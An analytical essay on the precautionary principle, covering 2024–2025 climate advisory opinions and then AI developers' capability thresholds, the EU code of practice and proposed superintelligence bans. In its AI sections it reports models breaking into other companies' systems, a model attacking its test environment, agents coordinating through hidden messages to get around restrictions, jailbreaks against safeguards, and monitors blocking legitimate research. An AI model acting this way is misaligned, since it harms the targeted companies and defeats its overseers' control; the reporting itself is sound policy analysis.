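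The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted its opinion on 29 May 2025, at the request of Chile and Colombia. The International Court of Justice gave its opinion on 23 July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The court was unanimous, as it had been in only four of its 28 earlier advisory opinions, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*.

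All three courts tied precaution to states' binding duties, which Article 3.3 alone does not clearly do. But they hardly needed precaution to reach their main conclusions, because they treated the basic science as settled.

### What governments argued

In comments to the International Court in August 2024, the United States (2024) argued that precaution is an approach to making decisions, not a rule of customary international law. Customary law consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it can bind a state that has not joined the relevant treaty.

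The best American argument was that governments have never agreed on what precaution requires. The Baltic Sea convention requires them to act, the Cartagena Protocol permits them to act, and the climate convention bars them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. The remedies vary too. The 1972 convention on dumping waste at sea banned the dumping of listed materials, while its 1996 protocol banned the dumping of everything except listed materials. The United States added that most versions do not specify how much evidence of a risk is enough.

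This is a good argument against a general duty to take precautions. It is weaker against the modest idea that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, which appears in many of the texts the United States cited.

The United States also relied on the court's past cases. New Zealand had invoked precaution against French nuclear tests, and Hungary in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube, but the judges did not recognise it as a customary rule in either case. In a 2010 judgment about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, they called precaution an approach and said it did not reverse the burden of proof.

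Other governments had similar doubts. The Nordic countries wrote that states had not endorsed precaution as a customary rule separate from the duty to prevent cross-border harm, and Kuwait called precaution's legal status uncertain.

In 2024 the United States referred to "unequivocal scientific findings" that human emissions were changing the climate, but it disputed which law applied. In its written statement that March, it had argued that states' climate duties come mainly from the climate treaties, and that a state would meet any more general duty by carrying out those treaties. If so, the precautionary text that matters most is Article 3.3, which uses the weak word "should".

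Nauru (2024), a small Pacific island state, began its comments on states' obligations by addressing a related claim. It said that certain other participants wanted the climate treaties to displace or limit general international law. The claim mattered because the islands had failed to get a duty of precaution into the convention in 1992, so any stronger duty would probably have to come from other law. The International Court rejected the claim, finding no conflict between the climate treaties and other rules, and no sign that governments had meant the treaties to replace them.

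### A guide to interpreting other rules

The International Court dealt with the status of precaution very briefly. In paragraph 158 of the opinion, which the United Nations circulated in August 2025, the judges quoted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and noted that, because of Articles 2 and 3.3 of the convention, "such measures should also be taken" under the climate treaties.

In paragraphs 161 and 172 they listed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply other rules. In paragraph 178 they added that these principles are not "standalone obligations" within the climate treaties.

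Suppose a government leaves its drained peatlands out of its national plan under the Paris Agreement because estimates of their emissions vary widely. On the court's reading, the government has not breached a separate duty of precaution. But the plan is supposed to reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and anyone judging whether it does can use precaution to reject uncertain estimates as a reason for the omission.

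The judges held that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement incorporate precaution, although neither mentions it, because their preambles refer to Article 3 or to the convention's principles. When the judges quoted Article 3.3, they stopped just before the condition about cost, as the campaigners in Paris had done ten years earlier.

The United States had argued that precaution should not even inform the interpretation of these treaties. The court disagreed, citing the same paragraph of its pulp mills judgment that the United States had used. In that paragraph, the court had accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting an environmental treaty, but had also said that it did not reverse the burden of proof.

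In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice did not decide whether precaution is customary law. It held that states have customary duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment, but did not include precaution among them. It also wrote "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, so it did not have to choose between the two terms.

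Article 3.3 probably did affect the list of guiding principles. Some governments wanted the court to apply the "polluter pays" principle, which comes just after precaution in the Rio Declaration. The judges refused, partly because the climate treaties do not mention it. If the 1992 convention had left out precaution too, the judges would have had less reason to treat precaution differently from "polluter pays", although they could still have relied on earlier decisions on it.

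### Precaution as part of due diligence

The court's more important passage is in paragraphs 293 and 294, on the customary duty to prevent significant harm. A state fulfils this duty through due diligence, a standard of care that depends on the state's conduct rather than on whether the harm occurs. The state must use all the means at its disposal, including passing and enforcing suitable laws.

The judges wrote that states must take appropriate measures where there is reliable scientific evidence of a risk. They added that states should not "refrain from or delay" prevention because of scientific uncertainty, and cited Principle 15 and Article 3.3. They also agreed with a 2011 opinion by a chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal, which held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

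This adds to Article 3.3 by making precaution part of a binding duty, so a state that ignores an uncertain danger may be breaking the law. It also gives some idea of how much evidence is needed, which governments left out of the article. "Plausible indications" is a low threshold, probably lower than the "sufficient evidence to identify a threat" that the island states proposed in 1991.

A government that plans to drain another large peatland could not ignore studies suggesting that this would release a lot of carbon dioxide. It would have to investigate, because the court also held that due diligence requires states to seek the scientific information they need, as far as they are able. But the passage on precaution does not settle what the government must do with the results. It might abandon the project, drain a smaller area or go ahead with safeguards.

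In general, the court expects more of a state when harm is more probable and more serious. A state must therefore take more care over a well-established danger than over an equally serious one that is only plausible. The Dutch Supreme Court came close to the opposite view in Urgenda, where it treated uncertainty about the temperature limits as a reason to do more.

The International Court expects states to use readily available technology for reducing harm, but it also accepts that the cost "may be a crucial factor" in what a particular state can reasonably be asked to do. If the technology itself carries risks, states should use it with "prudence and caution". Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that this warning could cover solar geoengineering. If so, the judges applied caution to remedies as well as to climate change, which Article 3.3 does not do.

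### Where the other two courts went further

In its 2024 opinion, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted a treaty with firmer language than the climate convention. Article 194 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to take "all measures" necessary to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution. The tribunal held that greenhouse gas emissions count as such pollution.

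That treaty does not mention precaution either. The tribunal found it in the definition of pollution, which covers potential as well as actual harm. It concluded in paragraph 213 that scientific certainty "is not required" and that states "must apply the precautionary approach". It added in paragraph 242 that a state breaches its duty if it does not adequately account for the risks, even if the evidence on their probability and severity is insufficient.

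The tribunal repeated the 2011 chamber's view that there was a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, but it did not say that this had happened.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) contains the strongest language. In paragraph 228 the judges paraphrased Article 3.3 to mean that a lack of full certainty "cannot" be a reason for postponing prevention, although the article's wording is "should not". In paragraph 229 they held that states must take "effective" measures against severe or irreversible damage even without scientific certainty. They based this partly on the rule that judges should favour the interpretation that best protects people.

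| | Law of the Sea Tribunal | Inter-American Court | International Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states have to do | They "must apply" precaution | They must take "effective" measures | They "should" not delay, and precaution "guides" their conduct |
| Evidence of risk | The duty holds even if evidence is insufficient | States know, or should know, of a possible risk of grave damage | "Plausible indications" |
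| Role of cost | Depends on each state's means | Depends on each state's responsibility and circumstances | May be crucial, depending on each state's means |

"Effective" is a more demanding word than "cost-effective", since a measure can work well and still be a very expensive way to reach the goal. However, the Inter-American judges accepted that the scale and cost of what a state must do depend on its responsibility for climate change and its circumstances.

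The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also went beyond precaution. According to its official summary, international law contains a peremptory ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment, meaning one that states cannot set aside, even by treaty. By contrast, under Article 3.3 the prospect of irreversible damage only limits the reasons a government can give for delay.

ITLOS also warned that geoengineering at sea would be unlawful if it turned one kind of pollution into another. A scheme that removed carbon dioxide from the air by polluting the ocean in some other way could therefore break the same treaty that requires states to cut their emissions.

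### How much precaution mattered

None of the three courts had a particular measure to approve or reject, so the effect of precaution has to be judged by their legal conclusions. The International Court of Justice would have reached almost the same conclusions without it. Relying on the IPCC, the judges found that the build-up of greenhouse gases "is causing significant harm" to the climate system, so they could conclude that states must prevent this harm without needing a rule about unproven danger.

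The high standard of care did not depend on precaution either. The International Court held that due diligence becomes more demanding when there is generally accepted evidence that serious harm is highly probable. The Law of the Sea Tribunal likewise called for a "stringent" standard because the best available science showed a high risk, and only then turned to precaution. This fits Angstadt's expectation that precaution becomes less useful in national courts as the science becomes firmer.

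Foster is more impressed, and praises the International Court for treating the principle with "thoroughness and care". That seems generous, since the Court gave it only a few short paragraphs, some of them largely quotation. Judge Hilary Charlesworth evidently thought the principle needed more explanation, and wrote about precaution and its connection with environmental impact assessments in a separate opinion.

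Foster also points out that the court did not examine the possible ways to limit warming to 1.5°C, for instance with or without removing carbon dioxide from the air. Precaution would have been much more useful there, because it is uncertain whether carbon removal will work. The Dutch Supreme Court had applied precaution to that question.

The International Court's position on small contributions to emissions may prove more important than its remarks on precaution. It held that the duty to prevent harm can cover emissions that are insignificant on their own, because the danger comes from the total. This answers the argument that one power station, or one country's vehicles, makes too little difference to matter.

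Precaution could still decide a later case about a less well understood danger, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. A government could not defend ignoring that danger just by showing that scientists disagree about when the collapse might happen. The claimant would have to persuade the judges that the signs of danger were plausible and that the government had done too little in response.

### Since the opinions

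The International Court's opinion did not noticeably restrain the United States. Seven months later, in February 2026, EPA repealed its endangerment finding and the government gave notice that it was leaving the climate convention.

Leaving the climate convention will end the United States' commitment to be guided by Article 3.3, but not any duties it has under customary law. The International Court of Justice held that a country outside the climate treaties can meet those duties by cooperating with the members in an equivalent way. If it doesn't, it has the burden of showing that its policies comply. This could make the American position harder to defend after February 2027, though the reason would be its absence from the treaties rather than precaution.

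The other two opinions carry less legal weight for the United States because it has ratified neither the law of the sea convention nor the American Convention on Human Rights.

A fourth opinion may follow. In May 2025 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights to clarify African states' climate duties, and the request was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026). The court could draw on the Bamako Convention, whose precautionary clause is broader than Article 3.3, although governments wrote it to address hazardous waste and pollution.

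## AI safeguards adopted before a danger is proved

No treaty has an equivalent of Article 3.3 for AI. The clearest precautionary decisions about AI come from the companies that build it, under rules they wrote for themselves. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, each put extra safeguards on a new product without knowing whether it was dangerous enough to need them.

These decisions followed the weak form of precaution. Both companies adopted the safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, but neither postponed its product because of the uncertainty.

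### Capability thresholds

A model is the trained program behind an AI product such as ChatGPT. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, so they have to test it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place.

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and pairs them with numbered levels of protection. Until May 2025, it released all its models under level 2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold for level 3 as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

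OpenAI has had a similar policy since December 2023. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development.

Daniel Steel divides a precautionary rule into three parts, which are the harm, the remedy, and how good the evidence must be. A capability threshold settles the first two beforehand and leaves the third open. Anthropic must apply the higher level of protection unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. When in doubt, it must therefore apply the higher protection, which goes further than Article 3.3. The burden of proof falls on the developer, although the developer also decides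 whether it has met that burden.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 protections, calling them a "precautionary measure". It had not determined whether the model needed them.

Most of Anthropic's tests can only rule a danger out. A model that does badly on them is safely below the threshold, but a model that does well may or may not have crossed it. Showing that it has is harder and usually requires a trial in which people attempt the dangerous task with the model's help.

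Anthropic describes one such trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average. A group that could also use Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The table compares this and three other results with the benchmarks Anthropic had set.

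| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the control group's score | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant extra risk |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules the danger out; above 0.8 points to it |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | More than 80% of the questions |
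| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Managed parts of the task, never all of it | A complete design that evades several screening methods |

The planning result was within Anthropic's limit, and every participant made mistakes that would have ruined the plan. But the groups were very small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, which is over the limit. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

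It is also unclear how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory. Anthropic concedes that such trials are a weak substitute for real laboratory work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg ask how the company got from these tests to its decision.

Anthropic did not wait for a clearer answer because it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. It also pointed out that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. A company that waits for proof will therefore delay protections longest for the models nearest the threshold.

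The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model.

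Classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic said this affected only a narrow range of requests and that the classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing, but it gave no figure for either. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the protections if the model turned out not to need them.

The precautionary rule probably changed this decision. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have cited the ratio of 2.53 and released the model with its old protections. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

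### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the model as High even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model was only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of small increases could take a model past the threshold. This is a good argument for precaution, because a company that demanded clear proof at every step might never see an increase large enough to count as proof.

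The test results were again mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, though all the models beat the average human score. On a test of correcting laboratory procedures, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the typical expert. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Other experts found that it still made errors that could delay a would-be attacker by months.

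OpenAI also quizzed people without a background in biology on making two biological agents, abrin and anthrax. With ChatGPT agent, the average score was 50.5% on abrin, compared with 44.7% without it, and 36.9% on anthrax, compared with 37.8%. Anthropic's trial, whose figures look much less reassuring, measured something different. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from its model, while OpenAI was testing whether its safeguards worked. The low scores in OpenAI's trial could mean that the model had little useful information to give or that the safeguards kept it from helping. OpenAI had also designed the trial to detect only a large effect.

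OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical advice on biology that could be used for good or harm. One automated monitor checked all of the product's traffic for anything about biology, and a second assessed whether that material was dangerous. Staff could ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

OpenAI set the monitors to catch as much dangerous material as possible, accepting that they would block some safe uses. On a set of difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. That error rate would be lower in everyday use, where few requests are so hard to classify, but the people wrongly blocked are mainly biologists with legitimate questions. OpenAI planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

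Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision in its *Risky Business* as a precautionary approach that other developers could follow. OpenAI soon treated its next major model, GPT-5, the same way.

As with Claude Opus 4, precaution probably determined which safeguards the product had, but there is no sign that it determined whether the company released the product. This made precaution a fairly small burden. In the terms of the 1990s debate about emissions, a small burden now is justified even if a severe threat is unlikely.

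### Astra and the critical threshold

By late 2025 OpenAI was applying the same reasoning to hacking. Its models' best score on one type of hacking exercise rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, would reach the next threshold, Critical. A model can reach that threshold by finding unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and working out how to exploit them, without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including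 during training.

OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because a different unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These pauses were partly a response to this accident, so they were not purely precautionary.

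The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. It also came with a precautionary rule. If the system raises its most serious type of alert and staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The burden of proof is thus on whoever wants to continue, as in the strong form of precaution. The rule is workable because a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse.

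On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

The suspicion of 7 August therefore proved correct. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its strictest controls on Astra would have started about 25 days later. The delay would have mattered because a model that can hack may do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

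Once OpenAI was sure of the danger, the remaining uncertainty was about how well the safeguards worked. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the disguised requests, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to stop those. It warned users that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

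### When precaution costs money

A delay of a few weeks is expensive for a company whose rivals are also releasing models. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It accepted both, but its rules had already become more flexible.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI dropped a promise in April 2025 not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. It would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company can relax its safeguards in this way only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and its protections remain stronger than its rival's.

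This resembles the coal company's argument that one more power station makes no measurable difference. The argument is somewhat stronger for AI, because someone who can already get dangerous help from one model gains less from a second, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the total. But every company can make the same argument, so the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest.

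Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is revising its framework again, following the breach and the findings about Astra. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as release.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 article, points out that safety policies like Anthropic's are voluntary in the United States, so a company can rewrite a promise that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has since changed its biological thresholds to separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, but it has kept the protections it introduced as a precaution. It treats the later model Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons and applies level 3 protections to it.

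In all three cases the company added safeguards and then released the model, so it is still unclear what a company would do if it could not make its safeguards good enough. OpenAI writes that developers must be willing to slow down in that situation, and it did slow down in August, though only for a few weeks.

The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of a rule that applies mainly to releases, since a company can obey it and still run a dangerous model on its own computers.

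### Companies as their own judges

Critics object that the companies write the thresholds, run the tests and decide what the results mean. One critic, who runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, writes in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim by OpenAI to have High-level security would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says it is very unclear how sure OpenAI would need to be that its safeguards against misuse work.

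The decision on Claude Opus 4 shows how much room there is for judgment. Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8, measured 2.53 and decided to be careful. A more hurried company could have called the model safe based on the same figures, and outsiders would have had trouble proving it wrong.

The companies mainly reply that they publish their results and let outsiders test their models. This is valuable. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, and OpenAI fixed them before release. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with outside testers but withholds some thresholds and results from the public because they could help an attacker. This excuse is reasonable, but the public cannot check it.

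Outside testers can find faults, but they do not make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, and senior management decides. The criticism is therefore largely right about who has the final word, although in the 2025 cases the companies chose to be more careful than the evidence required.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has given a regulator some say in these decisions. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code on how to meet them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

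In the seventh recital of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. They conclude that they should consider current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks.

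| | Article 3.3 | The code's recital |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "precautionary measures" | "Precautionary Principle" |
| When it applies | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Systemic risks, particularly those that science cannot yet fully assess |
| What follows | Governments should take measures, and should not postpone them for lack of full certainty | Companies should project trends forward when looking for risks |
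| Cost | Policies should be cost-effective | Not mentioned, but another recital asks for proportionality |

The recital is weaker than Article 3.3 in an important way, because it is about finding risks and doesn't mention delay. A company could follow it, identify a serious risk and still wait for more evidence before acting.

The commitments that follow are much stronger, although they do not use the word "precaution". Signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each model, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. When judging this, they must leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model's abilities, later improvements in those abilities, and safeguards that users get around.

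The code combines two of Stewart's versions of the principle. Its safety margin works like a carbon budget, with greater uncertainty meaning an earlier stop. Its rule about going ahead is close to the prohibitory version, since a company must justify its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. But the company has to show only that the risk is acceptable, not that there is none. It also proposes its own definition of "acceptable", so the code keeps part of the system that critics dislike.

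Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly.

The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must comply with the AI Act's duties in some other way, and signing does not prove compliance. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a month before OpenAI released Astra. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

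Enforcement will depend heavily on whether the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's own assessment. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's threshold, which is based on the computing used to train a model, might soon cover hundreds of models.

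The recital on precaution probably makes little difference, because the AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could enforce those duties without the recital. The recital may still help the AI Office in a dispute over a danger that a company left out of its assessment for lack of data, much as Article 3.3 can help a court interpret a government's climate duties.

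## Proposals to ban superintelligence and the case for waiting for evidence

Under the European code, a company may put a model on the market once it has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Many campaigners want governments to be far stricter about superintelligence, which they define as AI that can outperform every human at most mental tasks. Some would forbid it until scientists agree that it is safe, and others would forbid it permanently. This is the strong form of precaution. Critics reply that governments should regulate dangers for which there is evidence, and that a ban would itself do harm.

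### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for controls on AI, launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement's supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

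Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full text of the one-sentence statement. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

Under the statement, disagreement among scientists is enough to keep a whole technology off limits, which is nearly the reverse of Article 3.3, where such disagreement is no excuse for postponing protection. The closest older text is the World Charter for Nature, under which risky activities should not proceed until people fully understand their effects.

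The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. This resembles the rules for new medicines in one respect, since the developer has to make the case for safety. But a drug company knows which regulator it must convince and can start with small trials, whereas the statement doesn't specify who would judge safety or by what test. If nobody may build a superintelligent system, scientists would also have to rely on theory and weaker systems to judge whether one is controllable, and it is hard to see how they could agree that it is.

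The condition about public support is vague too. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes beyond the figures, because someone who wants regulation may still want their country to develop it first.

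### The 2026 bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that only match human performance. Even the later wording covers more than the 2025 statement, because a system can outperform people in general without outperforming every human.

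The bill would also prohibit any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several of these, including the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Work on other advanced systems, those trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, would stop temporarily (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

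The statement and the bill allocate the burden of proof differently.

| Proposal | What would lift the restriction | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | Supporters of the technology have to convince scientists and the public |
| Bill: superintelligence | Only a new law | Proof of safety makes no difference |
| Bill: precursor traits | Removing the trait, or a new law | In a prosecution, the government has to prove that the system has the trait |
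| Bill: other advanced AI | The department's approval, once it has rules | The developer has to satisfy the department |

The arrangement for other advanced AI is the most familiar of these and resembles the licensing of medicines. The permanent ban is stricter than the 2025 statement, because a developer who could prove that a superintelligent system was safe would still be breaking the law. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison.

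The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do, not for harm the systems have done. Any precautionary law does this, so the objection is to precaution itself. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) is more persuasive about the bill's breadth. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first it lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use.

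The trait worries people because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Casar now wants to start with a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

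The full bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors do not mention the precautionary principle in their announcement or summary, although their reasoning is precautionary.

### No second attempt

People usually make a technology safer by learning from its failures. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the cause and airlines correct it. Supporters of a ban think this won't work for superintelligence, because a system more capable than its makers might prevent them from correcting it. When Prince Harry signed the 2025 statement, he said, "There is no second chance." Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, argued that developers must first know that such a technology cannot escape human control.

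On this view, waiting for better evidence is dangerous even if the evidence will eventually come, because the first conclusive proof might be the catastrophe itself. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

Several warnings have already occurred. Bernie Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The office also said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got access to the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of hidden messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

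These incidents partly support both sides. People regained control each time, so the incidents are poor evidence that the first failure will be irreversible. But a two-week delay might matter a great deal with a more capable system.

Sanders's office also points out that the companies had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused part of its training for two weeks that August. But such a short pause does support the sponsors' view that a company facing competition will not pause for long unless the law requires it.

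Some AI company employees agree with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. His reasoning is close to maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst outcome, which Stephen Gardiner would use only if people care little about the gains they give up. Many signatories of the 2025 statement in effect claim that this condition is met, because they think more limited, controllable AI could cure diseases and provide most of the other benefits without superintelligence. But if superintelligence could go "extremely right", the gains might be too large to meet Gardiner's condition.

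The Future of Life Institute has since asked for more than the statement did. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to make AI companies guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable before developing them and again before release. A company can hardly guarantee the behaviour of a model it has not built, so the demand, taken literally, is a ban on anything much more capable than existing models.

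### What a ban might cost

Opponents of the bill think its sponsors ignore the people who would lose from it. The American technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argued in a statement on the day the sponsors announced the bill that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. It called these benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks "speculative". It wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

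Delay can cause irreversible harm. If a more capable system would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year, a three-year pause would result in 300,000 additional deaths. But the tangible benefits so far come from existing AI. The medical benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its dangers, and ITIF applies a stricter standard of evidence to the dangers. ITIF's argument is strongest if Reason is right that the bill would also outlaw current models. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs.

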